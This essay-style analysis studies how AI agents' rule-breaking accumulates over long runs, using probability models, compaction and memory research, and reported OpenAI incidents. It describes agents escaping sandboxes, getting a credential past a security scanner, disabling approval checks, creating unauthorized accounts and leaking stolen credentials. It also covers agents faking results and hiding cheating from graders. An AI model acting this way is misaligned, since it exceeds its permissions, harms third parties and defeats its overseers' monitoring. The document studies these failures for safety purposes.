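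That makes a never-solved task about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Some of the difference must come from a larger n, because an agent stops working on a task once it solves it, while an agent with an impossible task can continue until it runs out of budget, and OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up. But in the simple model, the chance of an overstep can't grow by a larger factor than the number of encounters does. With the same p everywhere, a never-solved task would need at least about 47 times as many encounters to account for the whole difference.

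That is possible, but it seems more likely that p was also higher on these tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, which would mean that p rose during a run. The board itself may have added to the difference, because agents could reply to messages about a task and other agents would then see the replies. Discussion on the board is also only a rough sign of how many oversteps a task led to.

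OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the agents could do, in some cases allowing far more than its public products do. The longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its test environment and eventually take part in the message board. This is better evidence than the comparison between tasks because OpenAI set the reasoning budget, whereas a task's difficulty could affect an agent's behaviour in many ways.

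Still, a larger budget can also give an agent more time to reason at each obstacle. The agent may then find more ways around the obstacle, including forbidden ones, and it has more room to work out a plan. The rise in participation could therefore come from more occasions to act on the same habits or from more time to plan, and the participation rates alone can't separate the two.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also reports preliminary experiments in which running the agents with Codex's instructions and harness reduced their tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. This suggests that p depends heavily on the setup as well as on the model. A hundredfold reduction in p would offset a hundredfold increase in obstacles, if the reduction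 held over runs that long. However, the result comes from the company's own test and covers only one kind of overstep.

### Evidence from several companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) covers a wider range of agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, gaining extra permissions or inventing results.

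METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. On long tasks, some of the runs that seemed successful involved cheating. These findings span several companies rather than a single evaluation, and they support the view that oversteps are concentrated in difficult tasks.

We can't estimate p from these incidents. METR gathered them from published reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so they aren't a random sample. A list of incidents also leaves out the times when an agent met an obstacle and stopped or asked for help. To estimate p, someone would have to count both the obstacles and the oversteps in complete transcripts.

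METR also says that, outside artificial scenarios, it is "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". We would expect this if agents overstep to get past the obstacle in front of them, whether from habit or as part of a plan for the task. We would also expect it if some agents wanted lasting power and hid it well. METR's other findings make hidden power-seeking on a large scale less likely, at least for the agents it studied in early 2026. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large group from a company that was actively looking for it.

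## What carries over between steps: permissions, processes and notes

An agent's habits can chain only if the result of one action lasts long enough to trigger the next. The model itself stores no record of the run, so the result has to last in the agent's context or its environment. If someone cleared the context and restored the machine to its original state after every action, the agent could still have a habit for every kind of obstacle, but no habit could build on the result of another.

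### Six kinds of persistent state

| Kind of state | What it preserves | Who can remove it | Whether it outlives the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Data, results and half-finished work | The agent, or anyone else with write access | Yes, unless someone deletes the whole environment |
| Credentials | The ability to log in to an account | Whoever issued them, by revoking them | Yes, until they expire or the issuer revokes them |
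| Granted roles | What an account may do | An administrator | Usually, because the role belongs to the account |
| Background and scheduled processes | Continuing activity | The agent, or the machine's administrator | Often; a scheduled process can even survive a restart |
| Memory notes | Whatever the agent chose to write down | The agent, its user or its developer | Yes, since that is their purpose |
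| Context summaries | The model's account of the task so far | The harness, or the model when it writes the next summary | Usually not |

If an agent deletes its copy of a credential without revoking the credential, any other copy still works for whoever finds it. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, agents in later evaluations could use them from there.

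Roles and accounts can also outlast the reason for them. OpenAI's internal package service supplies software to agents in test environments. In late June, an agent with administrator access to the service created a lasting account there. On 5 July, after the service had broken down under the agents' activity, responders found evidence of an unauthorized account. Processes, unlike the other kinds of state, keep acting without any further decision by the agent. The automatic restart in the database example would go on using the stored credential long after the agent had finished the copy.

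The last two rows of the table depend on what the model saves. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that stored all messages from the current run in a buffer, which was emptied before the next run. The agent could keep information for longer by writing it to a file. When a user asked it to choose different tasks, it did so in the next run, but it didn't write the feedback to the file, so the change didn't last. They used a small model and observed it informally, but the failure is a simple example of how an agent can lose a user's wishes even though its files persist.

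Context compaction replaces a long history with a context summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

### How permissions accumulate

An agent that gains one permission every 50 steps on average, and never gives any up, will hold about 10 after 500 steps.

Now suppose that it loses each permission with a chance of 5% per step, because the permission expires, someone revokes it or the agent hands it back. Let H be the expected number it holds. Each step changes H to 0.95H + 0.02, so H stops growing when the losses, 0.05H, equal the gains, 0.02. That happens at H = 0.4. More generally, with a gain of g per step and a loss rate of d, the expected number after n steps is

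Hₙ = (g/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ).

| Chance of losing each permission per step | Held after 50 steps | Held after 500 steps | Held after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a loss rate of 5% per step, the length of the run hardly matters after the first hundred steps. But a rate of 0.2% makes little difference in a run of 500 steps, because each permission lasts 500 steps on average. Losing permissions makes a substantial difference only if they last for a short time compared with the run, which is the basic argument for permissions that expire.

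The effect on chains is larger than these averages suggest, because many chains need several permissions at once. If an agent gains at most one permission per step and has a 5% loss rate, it has about a 6% chance of holding two or more at any given moment late in the run. If it never loses any, it is almost certain to hold at least two after 500 steps.

Both agents still gain about 10 permissions over those 500 steps, and each can use a permission while it lasts. The calculation also treats gains and losses as unrelated. In practice, an expired login is an obstacle, and an agent with a habit of storing credentials may respond by getting a login that lasts longer.

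### Limits that exist only in the context

Over a long run, an agent may keep its access to a system but lose track of the limits on that access. Suppose an engineer grants an agent a broad role and adds, "Only use this for the customer table." The server stores the role, so an agent that forgets it can rediscover it by checking its account or trying a command. But the condition may exist only as a sentence in the agent's context, in which case an agent that forgets it can't recover it from the server.

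Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar difference in agents that rebuilt existing programs from scratch. The agents had three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These rules appeared only in the first message, while the agents' work remained on disk, where they could reread it after each compaction. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions called for including constraints that should persist.

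About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. Fewer than 3% would have survived if every summary had independently lost each remaining rule at the initial rate of about 31%. The gap is likely due to large differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so an average over both doesn't describe either one well.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without those instructions. A developer may therefore not notice the loss. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, barely changed the task scores of the two models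 with the largest context windows.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing a rule from the summary changes what an agent does. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the rule survived.

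Even when the user repeated the rule after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. A summary can therefore misstate what the user wants as well as omit a limit.

In a stricter test, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the full history was in context, but after one compaction they broke the rule 30% of the time. To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen removed it by hand from one model's summary. That model then broke the rule 60% of the time, but never did so after Chen put the rule back.

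The effect of compaction depended on where the rule came from and what type of rule it was. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness kept intact, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message and by 45 points for rules stored as memory entries. Violations rose by 50 points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but only by 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing private data. A model trained to refuse these things can do so even if the summary omits the rule.

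These percentages don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because Chen used very short summaries and requests designed to conflict with the rules, and Wang and colleagues tested the inbox agent with only one model. Estimates of how many rules survive summarization also vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them, while summaries from the real sessions studied by Salle and colleagues kept 81%. Many of the constraints in those sessions were requirements for the product itself, which summaries rarely lose.

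Agents can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models formatting rules during a simulated debugging job and loaded their context with descriptions of extra tools. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but only 33% at the sixteenth. It still included a required incident number every time.

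Gamage attributes this to the model paying less attention to the rules as the context grows. Another possible factor is that each response with an incident number adds a reminder to the context, while a response without bullet points adds none. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference between bans and requirements, and the fourth followed nearly all the rules throughout. Gamage didn't test whether models start breaking bans on dangerous actions as quickly as bans on bullet points.

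*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It gives no figures for these findings.

The result suggests that forgetting caused some of the unwanted behaviour. An agent deliberately pursuing power could remember an instruction and still work around it, so better memory alone would help less. But forgetting can't explain everything, because in one run the same model openly wrote that it was getting around a security scanner.

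If compaction removes a limit, the agent becomes more likely to overstep at every later obstacle that the limit covered, even though its habits haven't changed. It can overstep without any tendency to break rules, because its context no longer shows that the action is forbidden. In the simple model of oversteps, the rate p can therefore rise with the length of the run.

In the program-rebuilding tests, agents started cheating before the first compaction, so they can't have started because compaction dropped a rule. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. OpenAI found that some of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to use compaction to hide signs of cheating from automated graders. However, none of the attempts it observed to alter records of tool use affected the logs that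 its graders or monitors saw.

### Habits that spread through memory

An agent can preserve a limit through compaction by writing it in its memory notes and rereading them. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes how a stored high-level goal can keep an agent from drifting towards actions that make sense only locally. But notes can also carry habits into situations where those habits don't belong.

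In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes about a user's preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, and then gave agents professional tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. The notes still affected the tool settings that agents chose. Across 105 scenarios, all eight models showed the effect, choosing worse settings 38% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. An agent with a note that its user hates delays might similarly ask for a broad role to avoid a second request, even on a system where the user would much rather wait.

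Notes can also preserve a workaround. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may find a complicated workaround for a simple problem and then store it as its normal procedure. For example, the agent in the database example might write, "Get the server-wide role first, then store a credential so the copy can finish." A later agent that followed this note would be carrying out a represented plan, whereas the first agent had reacted out of habit to one obstacle at a time.

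Removing the original cause of a change in an agent's behavior may not undo the change. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent received a new description of itself and accumulated 50 memory items while using it. After the agent got its old description back, its responses differed from the original ones almost as much as they had under the new description. The memory items may have carried the change forward, but a simpler explanation discussed in the paper is that almost any change to the context can noticeably alter a model's responses.

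### Traces that other agents find

Persistent state can also connect the habits of different agents. Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an ant that leaves a scent trail on its way back from food. Other ants follow and strengthen the trail without sending each other messages. AI agents can coordinate in the same way through shared documents and code repositories.

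*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens when agents don't know about each other. Four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and access to a storage area, which the instructions presented as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had half the information for the same problem. For example, one had to add up the digits of 861,298 and multiply the result by a number it didn't have. It saved its result, 34, and the other agent saved the missing number, 39. When the first agent checked the storage again, it found the 39 and submitted the right answer, 1,326. The second agent did the same with the 34.

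With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs of this kind. When the two agents each had private storage instead, they never solved the problem together. The habit of checking again mattered just as much. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", an agent read another's entry in only one of 50 runs. A second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, gave the same result.

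This is close to a direct demonstration of chaining. One agent's habit of saving partial results made another agent's habit of checking the storage useful, and neither needed to plan for a partner. However, the task text named the missing number, so the agents knew what to look for, and they looked a second time because they were instructed to, not because of a habit learned in training. Some models hardly ever coordinated, mostly because they didn't save their partial results. Claude Sonnet 5's agents read each other's entries in 2 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's agents did so in none of 100.

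Reading another agent's entry doesn't show that an agent meant to cooperate, either. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One read the other's number, judged it incorrect and submitted its own.

The notes that OpenAI's agents left in shared systems during training were traces of the same kind, and agents that found them sometimes inferred that other agents were using the same systems. An agent that believes others will read its notes can use them to send messages, as well as to save information for itself. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. At that stage, the agents needed only the shared login that OpenAI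 had given them for downloading software to post these notes.

On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over that day and the next it stopped giving the shared login to new research jobs. By 8 July, agents had a new message board. The agents that started it ran on a model whose training overlapped with the earlier board's use. OpenAI had removed the notes and the access, but not anything the model had already learned from them. Such learning may explain the new board, but OpenAI can't be certain, because agents had come up with the idea in May without an earlier board to learn from.

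## How errors and lost direction limit long chains

On a longer run, an agent meets more obstacles where it might overstep, but it also has more chances to fail. If agents usually break down after a few dozen steps, they will rarely run long enough for their oversteps to combine.

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability q, regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then qⁿ. With q = 99%, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. Its half-life, the number of steps it completes half the time, is

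ln 0.5 / ln q,

which is 69 steps. At q = 99.9% the half-life is 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability moves the limit a long way.

We can add breakdowns to the simple model of oversteps. At each obstacle, let the agent overstep with probability p, let the run end with probability f, and otherwise let the agent carry on. The chance that an overstep happens before the run ends is p/(p + f), and the chance of k oversteps is (p/(p + f))ᵏ, however long the task is. With p = 1%, the results are:

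| Chance that an obstacle ends the run | At least one overstep | At least three oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% |

Without breakdowns, a run with 1,000 obstacles has a 99.7% chance of at least three oversteps. If one obstacle in a hundred ends the run, that chance can't rise above 13%, however long the run. Breakdowns therefore strongly limit chains unless they are much rarer than oversteps.

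### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's data on task length fit a half-life model fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (a constant hazard rate), with task length measured by how long a person would need. METR's 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. On the same assumption, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

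Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks, succeeding about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict about 6%.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to the data, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

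S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1, rises with t if κ is larger and falls if κ is smaller. Every model had a κ below 1. The best ones were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a κ of about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

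| Length of the task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

An agent with κ = 0.6 completes the very long tasks about 60 times as often as the constant rate predicts. But we can't be sure of such figures, because Hamilton found that this curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but differ greatly at the extremes.

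The curve also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a fixed 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a fixed 5% chance. Agents then fail 27.5% of one-hour tasks. But when we compare success rates on five-hour and six-hour tasks, the risk in the sixth hour appears to be only about 7%, because few of the successes at that length are on hard tasks.

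Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects all these curves, so no amount of this kind of data can show that the hazard falls within a task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because the more often they agree, the more of the apparent decline comes from differences between tasks. Zhao found no model for which METR's repeated attempts clearly support a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the attempts conflict with a falling or constant hazard. However, this result relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer dataset it depends on how METR obtained the human times. It could mean that errors compound during a task, or only that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

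All these figures measure failed tasks, but a failed task doesn't necessarily end the run. An agent can make a fatal mistake early and keep acting for hours, so f may be much lower than the failure rate suggests.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how reliability changes over a long task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

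The models also got worse at individual turns as the task went on. To test whether the length of the history or the errors in it caused this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models coped better with long histories that were correct, but even very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, made more errors after seeing errors.

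Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Another test measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

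Self-conditioning shortens a chain if it makes the agent break down sooner. It could also strengthen one, because a history of oversteps might make further oversteps more likely. This second effect is a guess, because Sinha and colleagues tested mistakes, not forbidden actions. Their results for reasoning models suggest that both effects should be weaker in current agents, which usually reason before they act.

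### Failures that differ from run to run

Agents may also fail in a different way each time, which would make a steady drift towards power less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent from inconsistent failures with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

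They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually running each question or programming task at least 30 times per model. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same programming task, those with more actions than the median had more incoherent failures, although they scored about as well as the others.

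Making a model larger didn't reliably reduce incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the result is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

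This is good evidence against a single fixed scheme behind every failure, but weaker evidence against the idea that habits can add up to a plan. That is partly because the tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, training objectives that matched what people wanted. The researchers worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. One example of rewarding the wrong thing is OpenAI's timestamp task, in which an agent earned a reward after giving itself administrator rights.

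Inconsistent behaviour can also add up, because random steps cancel out only if some of them undo others. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of gaining a permission at each of 100 obstacles and never loses one. Different runs will end with different permissions, typically three to seven of them, but only 0.6% of runs will end with none.

### Retrying and rereading

The formula qⁿ applies when an agent gets one try at each step, but agents often retry, and retrying is one of the habits that can form a chain. Suppose each try succeeds 90% of the time. With one try per step, the agent completes 100 steps 0.003% of the time. With up to three independent tries, a step fails only if all three fail, which happens 0.1% of the time, so the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). This takes about 111 tries on average, since most steps succeed on the first try.

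Retrying is less effective if the tries tend to fail together or if the agent overlooks some failures. In each of these cases, a single try still succeeds 90% of the time on average:

| Situation | Chance of completing 100 steps with up to three tries each |
|---|---|
| Tries are independent, and the agent notices every failure | 90% |
| The agent can never do one step in a hundred | 34% |
| The agent overlooks one failure in ten | 31% |

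In practice, repeated attempts do tend to fail together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs were independent. The analysis covers whole tasks, not single steps, but an agent that fails once apparently often fails again for the same reason. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, much of the variance disappeared but the bias remained. They add that an agent acting in the world often can't try again from the same starting point, because it has already changed something.

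When retrying one method never gets an agent past an obstacle, another method may work, but it may exceed the agent's permissions. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being impossible within those permissions, an agent that respects them completes 100 steps at most 37% of the time, however often it retries. An agent that habitually borrows logins can finish more often. Such obstacles therefore limit agents that stay within their permissions more than agents that don't.

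Access failures, such as a refused write or an expired login, are easy to notice because they produce an error message, but a wrong running total looks just like a right one.

A reactive chain also needs less memory than a plan. In the adding task, the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier totals, which may be why wrong totals didn't disrupt their later steps. An agent in the middle of a twenty-step plan has to remember or write down which steps it has done and what the others are for. An agent copying a database through a reactive chain can instead check the server to see whether the copy is running, and the result can trigger its next habit. Nilsson's robots carried on after disturbances because they kept checking their surroundings, and an AI agent gets the same benefit only if it checks too.

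### After an agent loses its way

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods by email and told a second agent when to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that derailed, and in its worst run Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

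Most of these derailments began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had already arrived. The second agent then reported that it couldn't find them. The first agent could have solved this by checking again later, but it often tried to deal with a larger problem it had imagined instead.

A full context window doesn't explain why the models stopped making sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled. Across models, the day the window filled correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped.

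Some agents then stopped acting. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran. An agent that stops this way adds no more steps to the chain, but any credential or process it has already set up stays in place.

Other agents did aimless damage, or would have in a real business. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided that its business had closed, tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to continue. An agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money without delivering. It sent daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Each failed demand led to a stronger one, which is a kind of chaining, but the agent gained no money or access from it.

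Backlund and Petersson say that derailed agents rarely recovered, but a few did. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then reread an old email, noticed that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, restocked the machine and made some sales. It could recover because the goods and the email were still there. A credential can likewise remain available after an agent has been confused for a while.

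An agent can also keep working while its aim gradually changes, which researchers call goal drift. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) cites an error analysis of IBM's web agent CUGA, which often failed on tasks of more than about ten interactions because it lost track of subgoals or drifted from the original aim. In the paper's own tests on a set of web tasks, agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through in nearly half of all runs. Planning with explicit subgoals raised the success rate of such models by about ten percentage points. This suggests that habits alone are often not enough for an agent to finish a long task. The results don't show how much access an agent might gain before it gets stuck.

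Developers can train agents to stay on task for longer. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on very long trajectories, cut into overlapping pieces that each began with the task description. On a test of reproducing research papers, the model's average number of turns rose from 115 to 733 and its score from 38.6 to 55.9. The higher score suggests that at least some of the extra turns were productive.

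The newest models also run for much longer than those in the 2025 experiment. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions another version, Arena, in which several agents compete, each with one machine. A slide by Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, gives 2,000 turns for both new versions and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it lists (AI Engineer, 2026).

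TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 over the simulated year and fabricated supplier bids. The rules have changed, so this figure isn't comparable with those from 2025, and an average can conceal a run in which the agent lost direction. *AutoVend* points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Still, an agent that usually abandoned its business after a few months would be unlikely to set such a record.

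So derailed agents in 2025 usually stopped or did aimless damage, and only rarely recovered. Current agents probably recover more often, but the evidence is indirect. The closest example involving oversteps comes from OpenAI's hacking test, where agents that kept failing rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds ways of getting the same result.

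## Two documented cases of agents exceeding their limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two cases in which its agents exceeded limits the company had set. Outside investigators also read transcripts from the second case. In both cases, agents wrote openly about getting around limits, so habit alone can't explain what they did. But an agent can work out how to get past one obstacle without planning several obstacles ahead. For many of the steps, the accounts are detailed enough to suggest how far ahead the agents were planning.

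### OpenAI's long-running model

One case involves an internal model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in, but OpenAI reports that this one often kept trying.

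In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its result.

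The model was probably working toward the public submission for the whole hour, since it otherwise had little reason to look for a way out. If so, it exceeded its limits as part of a plan to complete the task. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it sought outside access for any other purpose.

OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub submission, which implies that they had also aimed to make it. The new model therefore overstepped because it was more likely to keep working at the obstacle, not because it had a new aim. It is less clear why it put the benchmark's instructions ahead of OpenAI's. It may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, since long runs made OpenAI's models more forgetful, but the company doesn't say so.

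OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same benchmark. The overstep thus produced something another agent could use, although in this case the effect was harmless and Opus credited its source.

In another run, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that weren't public. It tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a credential in the model's first attempt and blocked it, so the model found a way to get the credential past the scanner. It stated, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

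The model clearly planned the last step, because it knew what the scanner was for and acted to defeat it. But it apparently turned to other systems' solutions only after noticing that they existed, so it probably didn't have this outcome in mind when it started. Its openness with the user also makes a hidden scheme less plausible. OpenAI uses the episode to show that steps can each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would approve. That describes the early steps better than the last one, since getting a credential past a security scanner looks bad even by itself.

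OpenAI paused use of the model after such incidents. Before restoring access, it tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It gives three examples:

- The model needed a command-line tool for Linear, a service for tracking projects. It started a second coding agent with the usual approval checks switched off, although it could have reached the tool with them on.
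- A resource that had been available was missing. The model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines, without a good reason.
- Several searches got stuck and every command hung. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

These minor incidents look more like habit than the serious ones do. In each, the model responded to an ordinary obstacle with a much broader action than it needed. An agent would have had no reason to switch off the checks if it had worked out what the Linear tool required, but it might do so every time if it had learned that switching them off prevents refusals.

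This is an inference from the model's actions alone, because OpenAI didn't publish its reasoning in these three runs. The runs also don't show how often the model behaves this way, because OpenAI chose situations in which it had already misbehaved. OpenAI doesn't report that any of the three led to a further overstep. In the first several weeks after restoring access, the company saw no serious attempt to get around its safeguards.

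### How the Hugging Face attack developed

The other case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their report mainly covers the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's own report covers the whole incident.

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests, which it had interrupted after agents brought down its package service. Over the next few days it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI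 had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

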